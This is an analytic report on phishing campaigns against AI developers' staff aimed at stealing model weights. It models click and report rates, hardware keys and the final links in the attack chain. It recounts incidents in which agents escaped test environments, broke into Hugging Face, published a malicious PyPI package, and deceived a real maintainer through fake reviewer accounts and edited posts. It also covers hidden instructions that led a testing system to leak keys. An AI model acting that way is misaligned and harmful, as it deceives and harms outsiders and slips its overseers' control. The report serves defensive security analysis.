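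Anthropic says its staff log in with hardware keys tied to particular web addresses, which defeats fake login pages. Google said in 2018 that it required all its employees to use hardware keys. That rule presumably covers Google DeepMind if it is still in force. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify what kind of multi-factor authentication its staff use. OpenAI has mentioned "hardware-backed security" elsewhere, but it was describing how it deploys models. It does require keys from some outsiders. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reported that security researchers had until 1 September to set up a key or lose access to its most advanced cyber models. OpenAI may well have the same rule for employees without publicizing it.

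Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that developers let other software reach a model only through a narrow, hardened interface and monitor for attempts to copy the weights. It also notes that someone with ordinary access to a model can sometimes get around all these controls by working out approximate weights or design details from its answers, or by training another model to imitate it. The resulting model may be worse, but the attacker doesn't need access to the original weights file.

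OpenAI has had stricter measures for some years. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes a system for giving researchers temporary access, along with private network links and restrictions on outgoing traffic. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun "tenting" projects, so that only named team members could see or discuss the work, and had disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks.

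Both companies tightened their controls again in August 2026, after AI agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had cut back standing privileges, permissions that stay active whether or not anyone is using them. It also redesigned its networks so that one compromised program can't open a path to the internet by itself. Many research jobs remained paused until staff could move them to the new set-up. Anthropic announced similar changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic reduced standing access to systems containing weights and began blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

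These are good changes. They also show that, fifteen months after Anthropic announced caps on outgoing data, some staff still had more standing access to the weights than the company thought they should have, and its clusters could send data out unless someone had blocked it.

### How far away is one account?

Recent incidents support the view that access to one account falls far short of access to the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at outside vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key also worked on Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models at the time. The contractors could use the model, but nobody took weights or broke into the company's core networks. The researchers who got into OpenAI's main code repository that July reportedly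 found no weights there either, though neither group is known to have tried to steal any.

The opposing view is that policies overstate the separation between employees and the weights, because research requires close access to them. People who train a model have to load it, change it and move copies between machines, often under deadline. Anthropic's *Previous goals* includes a candidate project in which all staff, including researchers, would have worked with models through a controlled interface instead of the raw weights. The company chose two other projects. Some people therefore still worked directly with the weights in 2026, and probably still do.

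Strict separation is also unpopular with the people who work under it. One person familiar with OpenAI's restrictions told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, and the company later refined the approach. Such rules limit the damage from a stolen account that has no access, but they make each account with full access more valuable to an attacker. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it still needed to remove exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Such exceptions usually exist because someone needed them for their work, so they are likely to be most common where people handle the weights.

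Monitoring has gaps in the same places. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, notes that after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters. Anthropic aims to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027, with central records of all critical AI development and AI systems to analyse them. It has tested prototypes of research environments cut off from outside networks, but said in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It also says it can't promise any specific level of protection against future attackers.

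The two views are mostly about different employees. A recruiter, lawyer or salesperson is far from having access to the weights, and so are most engineers. But Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider includes anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process weights. An attacker who controls that person's laptop has many of the same powers, and Anthropic doesn't claim it can stop an insider who has them. The attacker is still worse off than a real insider, because they don't hold the physical key and can't talk to the approver in person.

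For an attacker who gets that far, the limit on outgoing data is probably the most important control left. A busy colleague may approve a request that looks routine, and a monitoring system may not cover the right cluster, but deceiving people doesn't reduce the terabyte of data the attacker has to move. The protection the limit gives depends on how low the developer can set it without disrupting researchers' and customers' work.

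## Could a weaker AI agent run such a campaign on its own?

An AI agent can probably already research employees, write to them and answer their replies without a person's help. But no agent is publicly known to have run a whole campaign alone and obtained an employee's login. The closest attempt came from one of the best models of its time, which spent more than a day deceiving the wrong people and failed. A weaker agent would probably be much worse at breaking into systems but only slightly worse at persuading people, so having better models than the attacker helps a developer more after an employee has been deceived than during the deception.

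### A deception nobody asked for

In the worst run of AISI's July 2026 test, an agent running on Mythos 5 worked for 34.5 hours and tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malware. According to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, the agent was supposed to break into a simulated network, and it searched the internet for terms from the exercise. Some of them happened to match a real project that had nothing to do with the test. The agent wrongly concluded that a computer in the simulated network would install the project's next release.

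The agent collected the two maintainers' email addresses, studied their activity on GitHub and opened accounts under false names. Then it submitted a plausible bug fix with malware hidden in it. It also sent five file transfers from invented senders, two of them containing malware. AISI couldn't establish whether anyone opened them.

Another GitHub user tested the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainer. The agent denied the problem. It also used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found the code safe, and timed the comments to look unrelated. When that failed, it edited its earlier posts and claimed the malware was left over from development. The maintainer rejected the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the user who gave the warning as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student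 in Texas.

No person directed any of this, so it is the best evidence so far that an agent can do the research, use false identities, write the messages and respond to objections by itself. The agent's judgement was poor, though, because even if the maintainer had accepted the code, the agent would have been no closer to the simulated network. An agent sent after a particular AI developer would at least know which company to attack, and could find many of its staff online, but it would still have to work out which of them have access to anything valuable.

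AISI is uncertain how far the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). That uncertainty makes it harder to predict whether an agent would choose to deceive someone, but it matters less when a person directs the attack, because that person can tell the agent to deceive people.

By AISI's counts, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included unauthorised actions on the internet. The other five models took none in 44 runs. But nobody had asked them to deceive anyone, so the differences between models are also weak evidence of their ability.

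### Break-ins without deception

The main break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that July involved no reported deception of people. Gooding writes that AISI saw this as the largest difference between those incidents and its own.

On 8 July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet, using a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software. They then found login tokens that users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, had left exposed online. Using these tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, the agents got into part of its production infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into other outside accounts, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). *More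 AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported two further escapes by OpenAI's models that August.

One of the incidents Anthropic found did involve a trick, though it required no conversation. Mythos 5 read a fictional company's setup instructions, which told new programmers to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's automatic scanner. Mythos 5 stole the security company's credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into its systems.

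In these cases the agents had an easier way in than persuading someone. AISI's agent turned to people after its instructions mistakenly barred the intended way into the network. The sample is small, but it suggests that an agent might try deception mainly when technical routes seem closed. A developer that has fixed its exposed credentials and weak passwords could therefore see more phishing from agents than one that has not.

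### How much work attackers hand over

Outside tests, people have directed every well-documented attack of this kind, though they have been doing less and less of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

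People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen credentials to go deeper, and deciding what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the labour is based partly on the number and speed of requests, so it doesn't mean that Claude alone would have achieved 80% to 90% of the result.

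Claude also made things up and frequently overstated its findings. It said it had obtained credentials that turned out not to work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. An agent working alone could check a credential by trying it, but each failed login would leave a record the defender could find.

The operation was a technical intrusion, and Anthropic doesn't describe any phishing of employees. The only deception it describes is that the operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were carrying out defensive tests.

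Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group whose activity fits public reporting on Russia's Midnight Blizzard. The group had AI register web addresses, set up servers, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. The human operator stepped in mainly to improve the instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, largely by device-code phishing, and copied email from at least eight.

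This is stronger evidence than any laboratory experiment that AI can do the routine work of a phishing campaign against real targets. Anthropic doesn't say how many people received the emails, so the success rate can't be calculated. Across all its cases, including this one, Anthropic found that people kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

### The campaign, task by task

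The evidence is uneven across the tasks that make up a campaign.

| Task | AI without people | AI with people in charge | No known public example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Chose a real software project by mistake | Filters long lists that people supply | Finding the right employee at a guarded company |
| Research | Profiles of email recipients and maintainers | Target lists for espionage | – |
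| Writing | Tailored emails in experiments | Phishing against governments | – |
| Sustained correspondence | Hours of argument with suspicious strangers | Conversations from a cloned account | Weeks of contact that end in a stolen login |
| Live calls | Calls to volunteers playing a role | Software dials, people probably talk | A real employee giving an agent a login |
| Accounts and servers | Free email and GitHub accounts | Verified accounts in bulk, phishing sites | Paying for a long campaign from its own income |
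| Using the access | Break-ins during tests | Bulk data theft within hours | Theft of guarded model weights |
| Reacting to setbacks | False reviewers, an appeal against a suspension | Automatic repair of detected malware | Recovering after a company has raised the alarm |

Writing is no longer the difficult part of such a campaign. The experiments in which AI-written emails got good click rates used models from 2025 or earlier, which were far weaker than today's best.

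Choosing targets still depends on people, as one fraud case shows. Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency scammer's server, left open to the internet, that held about 885,000 phone numbers. The scammer used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to tidy a list of more than 100,000 Polish numbers and to run software that checked which belonged to customers of a cryptocurrency exchange. A check of 316,002 German numbers had found 43,066 customers, or 13.6%.

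Rapid7 infers that people handled the calls individually, with software to do the dialling, because one of the scammer's control panels recorded only 20 successful lookups of potential victims and six phishing emails in about two weeks. Nothing in the case suggests that an AI phoned 100,000 people. The AI mostly saved the scammer the work of sorting through strangers, which is less useful against a single AI developer, whose employees often name their employer and job online.

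Sustained correspondence is the most important task that no agent is known to have completed. The hackers who deceived the maintainer of Axios, the software library, spent two weeks winning his trust, and they appear to have been people. One partial example of AI in this role is an influence operation, found by Anthropic, that cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts in Iran. Memory doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because a group of Chinese-speaking hackers had their agents save target lists, stolen credentials and instructions so that they could resume a campaign where they had left off. An agent that can do this and write fluently can probably keep a friendly exchange going for weeks. It is less clear whether it can tell what to ask for and when.

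ViKing's automated live calls got logins, but only from volunteers playing a role. A current system would still have to handle a real employee who offers to call back.

Agents are already fast once they have a working credential. Members of ShinyHunters, a loose group of criminals who steal data and demand payment, used Claude in a series of break-ins. In one, they went from one token stolen from a programmer to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. A security team that reviews suspicious logins the next morning would be too late to stop the first break-in. But Anthropic doesn't say that these victims had controls like those a strict AI developer puts around its model weights, so we can't tell from this case how long such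 controls would last.

### Money, accounts and a place to run

An agent has some advantages over a human criminal. It doesn't get bored, and AISI blamed its incident partly on how persistently the agent pursued its goal. It can also work on many targets at once. Anthropic found individual operators handling dozens of victims in parallel, and OpenAI warns that attackers may adopt groups of cooperating agents. Nobody can arrest an agent, either, so the threat of prison won't make it give up after someone has exposed it, though this advantage is smaller when the agent has an owner who can go to prison.

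A weaker AI agent's handicaps are mostly practical. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5, one of the most capable models available, needed an email address to open an account, but the email provider required a phone number. The model couldn't find a free number, and it tried several ways of getting money to buy one, all of which failed. Eventually it found an email provider that didn't require a number.

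AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) found this pattern earlier, when it tested five models on 86 tasks that an agent would need to copy itself and keep running without help. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could rent cloud computers and copy model weights out of systems with simple protections, but the models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now very old, so the result is more useful for identifying likely difficulties than for measuring what agents can do today.

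Criminals have since found ways around identity checks. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report had an automated system that signed up for accounts, passed the checks and stored the verified accounts for later. Check Point Research describes AI-based kits that produce false documents and video for the checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. An agent could use such a service to pass identity checks, but it would have to pay for access or steal it from a paying customer.

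Attackers can steal computing power too. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on other people's API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service at the key owner's expense. Such access can end at any moment if the owner notices the bill. An agent that uses an open-weight model doesn't need an AI company's permission, but it needs graphics cards, and their owner can switch them off.

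Agents also depend on services that can block them. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package. GitHub suspended an account that AISI's agents had used, and an agent appealed while posing as a human. A phishing campaign needs web addresses, email accounts and perhaps phone lines, and any of the companies providing them might notice it.

Running agents repeatedly makes the campaign easier to uncover. In AISI's test, agents in separate runs found and reused accounts and messages that earlier agents had left on GitHub. OpenAI's agents built a shared message board inside the company's systems. Sharing saves work, but a defender who discovers one account or message can use it to find the others.

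Defenders still have to act on what they find. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning by its agents, but the staff on duty traced the activity to the test and decided it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after another alert, the company found that agents had taken control of the service that supplied their software. It took the service offline and blocked the flaws it had found, but resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. On 19 July, OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to the Hugging Face break-in, which had ended six days earlier. AISI did better and contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had already been active for three days.

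Researchers quoted in Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* disagree about whether to worry more about agents or the people who use them. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers have repeatedly acted in ways nobody authorised, and that the companies haven't managed to stop this despite strong financial reasons to do so.

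For phishing, the evidence so far favours Mitchell's view. A person can supply the money, accounts and judgement that agents have lacked, and every publicly known campaign in which AI-run phishing obtained real logins had people behind it. Hobbhahn's concern applies more to the developer's own agents, which already run on the company's computers and so don't need to obtain money or hosting.

### A few months behind

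The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December 2026. The gap is wider in hacking, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

Epoch estimates that in October anyone could download a model about as good at hacking as the best closed models of March or April. The Chinese group used Claude half a year before those closed models. An attacker can therefore probably get a free model that is better at hacking than the one that group used in 2025.

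A developer's actual lead is longer because it also has unreleased models. For example, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did much of the work in the Hugging Face break-in. A developer can use such a model to look for flaws in its own systems, review code changes and read logs before attackers have anything comparable. This should help most against the later steps of an attack, when the intruder is exploring a network and looking for a way to the weights.

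A company's better model helps less when the attacker is talking to an employee, because it can't protect the employee unless it sees the message or request in time. AI email filters can check some messages, but they don't cover calls to personal phones. Persuasion also seems to need less capability than hacking does. In the Utrecht thesis, GPT-4o did no better at phishing than its cheaper version, and ViKing got its logins with a model that was already old by 2026.

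The attacks in Anthropic's 2026 report support this. All of them used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus except one, which involved copying a model's abilities through its answers. None of the phishing or hacking used Anthropic's more powerful Fable and Mythos models, so the Russian group ran its phishing on a weaker model and still got into the email of at least eight organisations.

An attacker with a weaker model may also face refusals. Claude declined to help the cryptocurrency scammer disguise malware, so the scammer switched to Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, and tried to persuade it to ignore its safety rules as well. It isn't known whether Kimi complied. But an attacker can keep trying with an open-weight model without anyone noticing, or retrain it to stop refusing.

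Someone has already used weaker models to try to get access to a stronger one. The Russian-speaking criminal with the automated sign-up system first attacked a company that supplies AI services. Hidden instructions in material sent to the company's automated testing system made the system hand over its credentials, including keys for several developers' models. The criminal then used similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

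Every attempt to reach the unreleased model failed, and Anthropic says the criminal never got into its own systems. The stolen keys belonged to customers and only gave access to models already on sale. A person chose the goal and directed the campaign, so this wasn't an agent working alone. The deception that worked also targeted an AI system rather than an employee. But the case shows that criminals want unreleased models enough to spend days trying to get one, and that they expect to get in through a supplier.

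## What are the odds for a campaign against a whole company?

If an attacker phishes everyone at a large company, somebody will almost certainly fall for it, and somebody else will probably report it. The outcome then depends on how fast the company acts on the report and on what the deceived employee's login gives access to. In the example below, requiring hardware keys cuts the chance that a campaign obtains a working login to about a fifth. That reduction is partly based on assumed values and could easily be much larger or smaller.

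### When one success is enough

Suppose an attacker who needs only one success writes to n employees, and each has the same chance p of falling for the message. The chance that all of them resist is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one falls for it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Czybik and colleagues measured a 10% click rate for AI-personalised emails. If p is 10%, the attacker has a 65% chance of at least one click from 10 employees and a 99.5% chance from 50. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a much lower median click rate of 1.4%, from 8,395 simulated email campaigns. At that rate, the attacker has a 51% chance of at least one click from 50 emails and a 99.9% chance from 500. The median for simulated attacks by phone and text message was about 2%, though Verizon had data on only 35 such campaigns.

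The value of p depends heavily on the message. UC San Diego Health, a medical centre, sent simulated phishing to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023, using ten different emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked the link in one about vacation policy. These were ordinary templates that used no personal details or AI.

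In the first month, 9.7% of the employees clicked. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to click on any given email, the figure would have been nearly two-thirds, so the clicks were only mildly concentrated among a minority of employees. A company therefore can't solve the problem by finding its careless employees and restricting their access.

### When somebody reports it

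The formula leaves out the employees who recognise the message and tell the security team. Suppose each recipient falls for it with chance p, reports it with chance r, and otherwise ignores it. Nobody reports with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. That includes the cases where everybody ignores the message, which have probability (1 − r − p)ⁿ. Subtracting them gives the chance that someone falls for it and nobody reports it:

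(1 − r)ⁿ − (1 − r − p)ⁿ

When p and r are both 10%, this chance peaks at about 27%, with six recipients. Each extra email makes it more likely that the attacker succeeds, but also that someone reports the attack. With 50 recipients, somebody almost always reports, so the chance falls to 0.5%.

The best available reporting rates come from simulated campaigns. About 21% of employees with recent training reported a simulated phishing email, compared with a base rate of 5%, according to Verizon figures quoted by DomainTools (2025). Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) defines recent training as training within the previous 30 days, and compares 36,325 campaigns among recently trained staff with 68,492 among others. The table combines these rates with the two click rates above, and also includes 10% and 30% as round numbers.

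| Falls for it (p) | Reports it (r) | Highest chance of an unreported success | Recipients at that point | Chance with 50 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 40% | 10 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 6 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 21% | 16% | 3 | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 30% | 13% | 2 | under 0.001% |
| 1.4% | 5% | 9% | 17 | 4.0% |
| 1.4% | 21% | 2.7% | 4 | under 0.001% |

At every reporting rate in the table, the attacker does best with a small number of recipients. A campaign against a whole company is therefore a poor way to get in unnoticed.

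A patient attacker has better odds than those in the table. If the attacker writes to one person at a time and stops after the first success, the chance of succeeding before anyone reports a message is p ÷ (p + r). When p is 10%, that chance is 67% if r is 5% and 32% if r is 21%. Reporting still helps, but much less than against a mass mailing.

### What a report has to achieve

The formula assumes that a single report ends the whole campaign. That happens only if the report arrives before the attacker has finished, someone reads it, and the security team finds the other recipients.

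The odds depend heavily on how quickly the company acts on reports. Suppose 10% of recipients report the message, but the company acts in time on only one report in ten. Only 1% of recipients then make a useful report, and the attacker's chance of success with 50 recipients rises from 0.5% to 60%. Even the few minutes that Cloudflare needed in 2022 might have been too long if its staff had logged in with one-time codes.

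The other recipients are easy to find when they all got the same text. AI-written emails can all be different, but they may still share other features. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have reliably detected their emails by the names of the invented senders, which their system reused. An attacker who gave every email its own sender, web address and story would leave much less to search for. If the emails had nothing in common, a report would protect only the person who made it, and the attacker's chance of success would go back to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

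Employees also have to know that they should report suspicious emails. The Braunschweig staff had instructions to delete them. An employee who does so is safe, but nobody else learns about the email, so in the formula deleting it counts as ignoring it.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats falling for a message and reporting it as mutually exclusive. Some people click, realise their mistake and report it straight away. A company that punishes people for clicking will probably receive fewer of these reports.

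### Employees don't decide independently

Both formulas treat each employee's reaction as unrelated to everyone else's. This is doubtful, because they are often reacting to the same message.

In the San Diego study, one email fooled 1.8% of recipients and another fooled 30.8%. An attacker who can't tell which is better, picks one at random and sends it to ten people has a 57% chance of at least one click. That is the average of a 17% chance with the weak email and a 97% chance with the strong one. Applying the simple formula to the two emails' average success rate of 16.3% gives 83%, which is too high.

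Shared reactions hurt the attacker here, but they can also weaken the protection from reporting. Suppose p is 10% and the reporting rate averages 10%, but half of all campaigns are so convincing that only 2% of recipients report them, while 18% report the rest. With 50 recipients, the chance of an unreported success is then 18%, compared with 0.5% if every campaign had a 10% reporting rate. The reassuring figures for large campaigns therefore hold only if no email seems plausible to almost everyone. Better AI-written messages could help attackers more by increasing the chance of such an email than by raising the average click rate.

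Colleagues also talk to each other. One sceptical person in a shared office or team chat can warn the others in seconds, but a colleague who says "I got that too, it's fine" helps the attacker.

Repeated campaigns also add to the risk. Verizon found that large organisations detected a median of 48 text-message phishing campaigns a year on the mobile devices they managed. If each campaign had a 0.5% chance of succeeding without being reported, the chance of at least one such success in a year would be about one in five. This calculation treats campaigns as independent, although a company that has just caught one is more alert to the next. But an AI agent can keep trying at very little cost, so a small chance of success per campaign doesn't make a company safe.

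### Does training help?

Training seems to do little to stop people clicking. At San Diego, everyone who clicked on a simulated email was supposed to see a training page, except a control group that saw an error message. Across all the emails, the trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Ho and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of trained and untrained companies. They also found no link between clicking and how recently someone had completed the compulsory annual course.

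One reason is that people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a phishing link later, but people who finish training may already be more careful.

Ho and colleagues describe an earlier 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees, by Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich, in which people who received training after clicking did worse afterwards than those who received none. In a smaller follow-up, training reduced clicks slightly, but no more than an email warning people of the consequences of failing again, so training may help mainly by reminding people that phishing exists.

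Cutting the click rate by 1.7 points would hardly affect a large campaign. If p falls from 10% to 8.3%, the chance that at least one of 50 people clicks falls from 99.5% to 98.7%. Raising the reporting rate from 5% to 21% would do far more, cutting the chance of an unreported success from 7.7% to almost nothing. But Verizon's reporting figures don't come from a randomised experiment, and companies that train staff every month may differ from others in many ways. The San Diego study didn't measure reporting. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, though the case for teaching people to report is good.

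### Can AI catch the emails first?

A language-model filter could stop many phishing emails before anyone sees them. When Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 381 emails for suspiciousness, it caught 97.25% of the phishing and raised no false alarms. The ordinary spam filter at Braunschweig caught almost no phishing.

The result is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate because only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine emails would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 18. Even a 1% false-alarm rate matters in practice, because a company that receives 100,000 outside emails a day would wrongly flag 1,000 of them.

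The phishing emails weren't typical either. Of the 363 in the test, 250 were AI-written messages to invented people and 51 were AI-written messages from the researchers' own experiment. Claude caught all of these and all nine written by experts. It caught 81% of the 53 everyday phishing emails, missing about ten, although the researchers had expected these to be easy to catch.

Detection also depended on the model. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails sent to real people and wrongly flagged 2 of the 18 legitimate ones. In a smaller test, models did much better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what its purpose was, but asking about suspicion made Mistral's model flag many legitimate emails. These models are old, and current ones probably do better.

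Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion. Checking the address works when it is newly registered, but would help less against a message from a colleague's or supplier's hijacked account. Heiding and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Opara and colleagues, in which GPT-4o wrote phishing emails that got past major email providers' filters. In the same study, a detection method based on writing style reached 96% accuracy. A method that does well in a test can still fail in an inbox, because attackers can change their emails after the test.

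### One campaign, two companies

In a hypothetical campaign, an attacker emails 100 employees at each of two AI developers that differ only in their second login step. The first uses texted codes, and the second requires hardware keys everywhere.

| Link in the chain | With codes | With keys | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | 100% | 100% | Close to the filter test at Braunschweig |
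| Employee clicks | 10% | 10% | Measured at Braunschweig |
| Clicker enters a password | 25% | 25% | Assumed |
| Password gives a working login | 24% | 0% | Google's 2018 data for codes, the design of the keys |
| Attacker gets in some other way, per employee | 0.1% | 0.1% | Assumed |
| Login leads to the model weights | 10% | 10% | Assumed |
| Weights leave the company | 10% | 10% | Assumed |
| Nobody stops the attack in time | 10% | 10% | Assumed |

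"Some other way" covers everything a key doesn't prevent, such as a malicious file or a help-desk worker who registers the attacker's device.

At the company with codes, each email has a 10% × 25% × 24% = 0.6% chance of producing a login, or 0.7% after adding the 0.1% for other ways in. The chance of at least one working login from 100 employees is 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%. At the company with keys, only the 0.1% remains, so the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, which is about a fifth of the chance at the company with codes.

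The assumption that 25% of those who click enter a password looks reasonable. It implies that 2.5% of all recipients do, and at Cloudflare at most 3.9% did (3 of at least 76 employees). If only 2.5% of those who click enter a password, the chance at the company with codes falls from 50% to 15%. If all of them do, it rises to 92%. The 24% figure for stolen passwords that lead to a login is probably too low for 2026, since relay phishing is now much easier to buy. If every stolen password led to a login, the chance at the company with codes would be 93%. None of these changes affects the company with keys.

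The comparison is much more sensitive to the other ways in. Making them ten times rarer or ten times more common gives these results:

| Other ways in, per employee | Working login with codes | Working login with keys | Advantage of keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 46% | 1% | 46 times |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9.5% | 5 times |
| 1% | 80% | 63% | 1.3 times |

Security keys protect a company well if it has closed the other gaps, but a careless help desk removes most of that protection. No public data show the success rate of these attacks at any AI developer.

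### How much a fast response changes

So far, the example counts reporting only in the last link, as part of the assumed 10%. With 100 recipients and a reporting rate of 5%, there is a 99.4% chance that somebody reports the email. If any report ended the attack at once, the chance of a working login would fall from 50% to 0.3% at the company with codes and from 9.5% to 0.06% at the company with keys.

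The true values are somewhere in between. Many reports would come too late to stop a relayed code. Some ways of getting around a key take longer, especially if the company waits a day before a replacement key gives access to anything sensitive. Fast reporting may therefore help the company with keys more than the one with codes.

An attacker who wants the model weights would probably write to fewer people. Suppose a human expert writes to five infrastructure engineers and gets the same 24% click rate as the expert at Braunschweig. With the other values unchanged, the chance of getting a working login that nobody reports is about 6% at the company with codes, 20 times the chance for the mass campaign. At the company with keys, it is 0.4%, about seven times the mass campaign's chance. The engineers' accounts are also more likely to lead to the weights.

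### The links nobody has measured

The odds for the last three links in the chain are pure guesses. Developers don't publish how often an intruder with one employee's login could reach the weights, copy them out or escape notice, and there is no known theft to use as an example. If each link has a 10% chance, all three succeed one time in a thousand. A campaign of 100 emails would then steal the weights about once in 2,000 tries against the company that uses codes, and once in 10,500 against the company that uses keys.

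Changing those guesses by a factor of ten affects the results more than anything else does. If each of the three chances is 1%, the results are about one in 2 million and one in 10.5 million. If all three steps are certain to succeed, the results are about one in two and one in ten. The chance of theft at the company with keys is about a fifth of the other company's in every case, but the chance at either company varies by a factor of a million. The calculation is therefore useful for comparing the two companies, but not for forecasting the risk at a real one.

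Which improvements help most also depends on the late links. If the company with codes in this example kept them but made it ten times harder to copy the weights out, its risk would fall to about one in 20,000, lower than at the company with keys.

A developer can replace several of these guesses with its own measurements. Simulated campaigns can measure how many people click, how many minutes pass before the first report, and how many more pass before the security team acts on it. Test calls to the help desk can measure how often attackers would get in that way. Staff who play the attacker can start from an ordinary employee's account and see how far they get. The developer can also transfer a harmless file the size of a model to see whether anyone notices.
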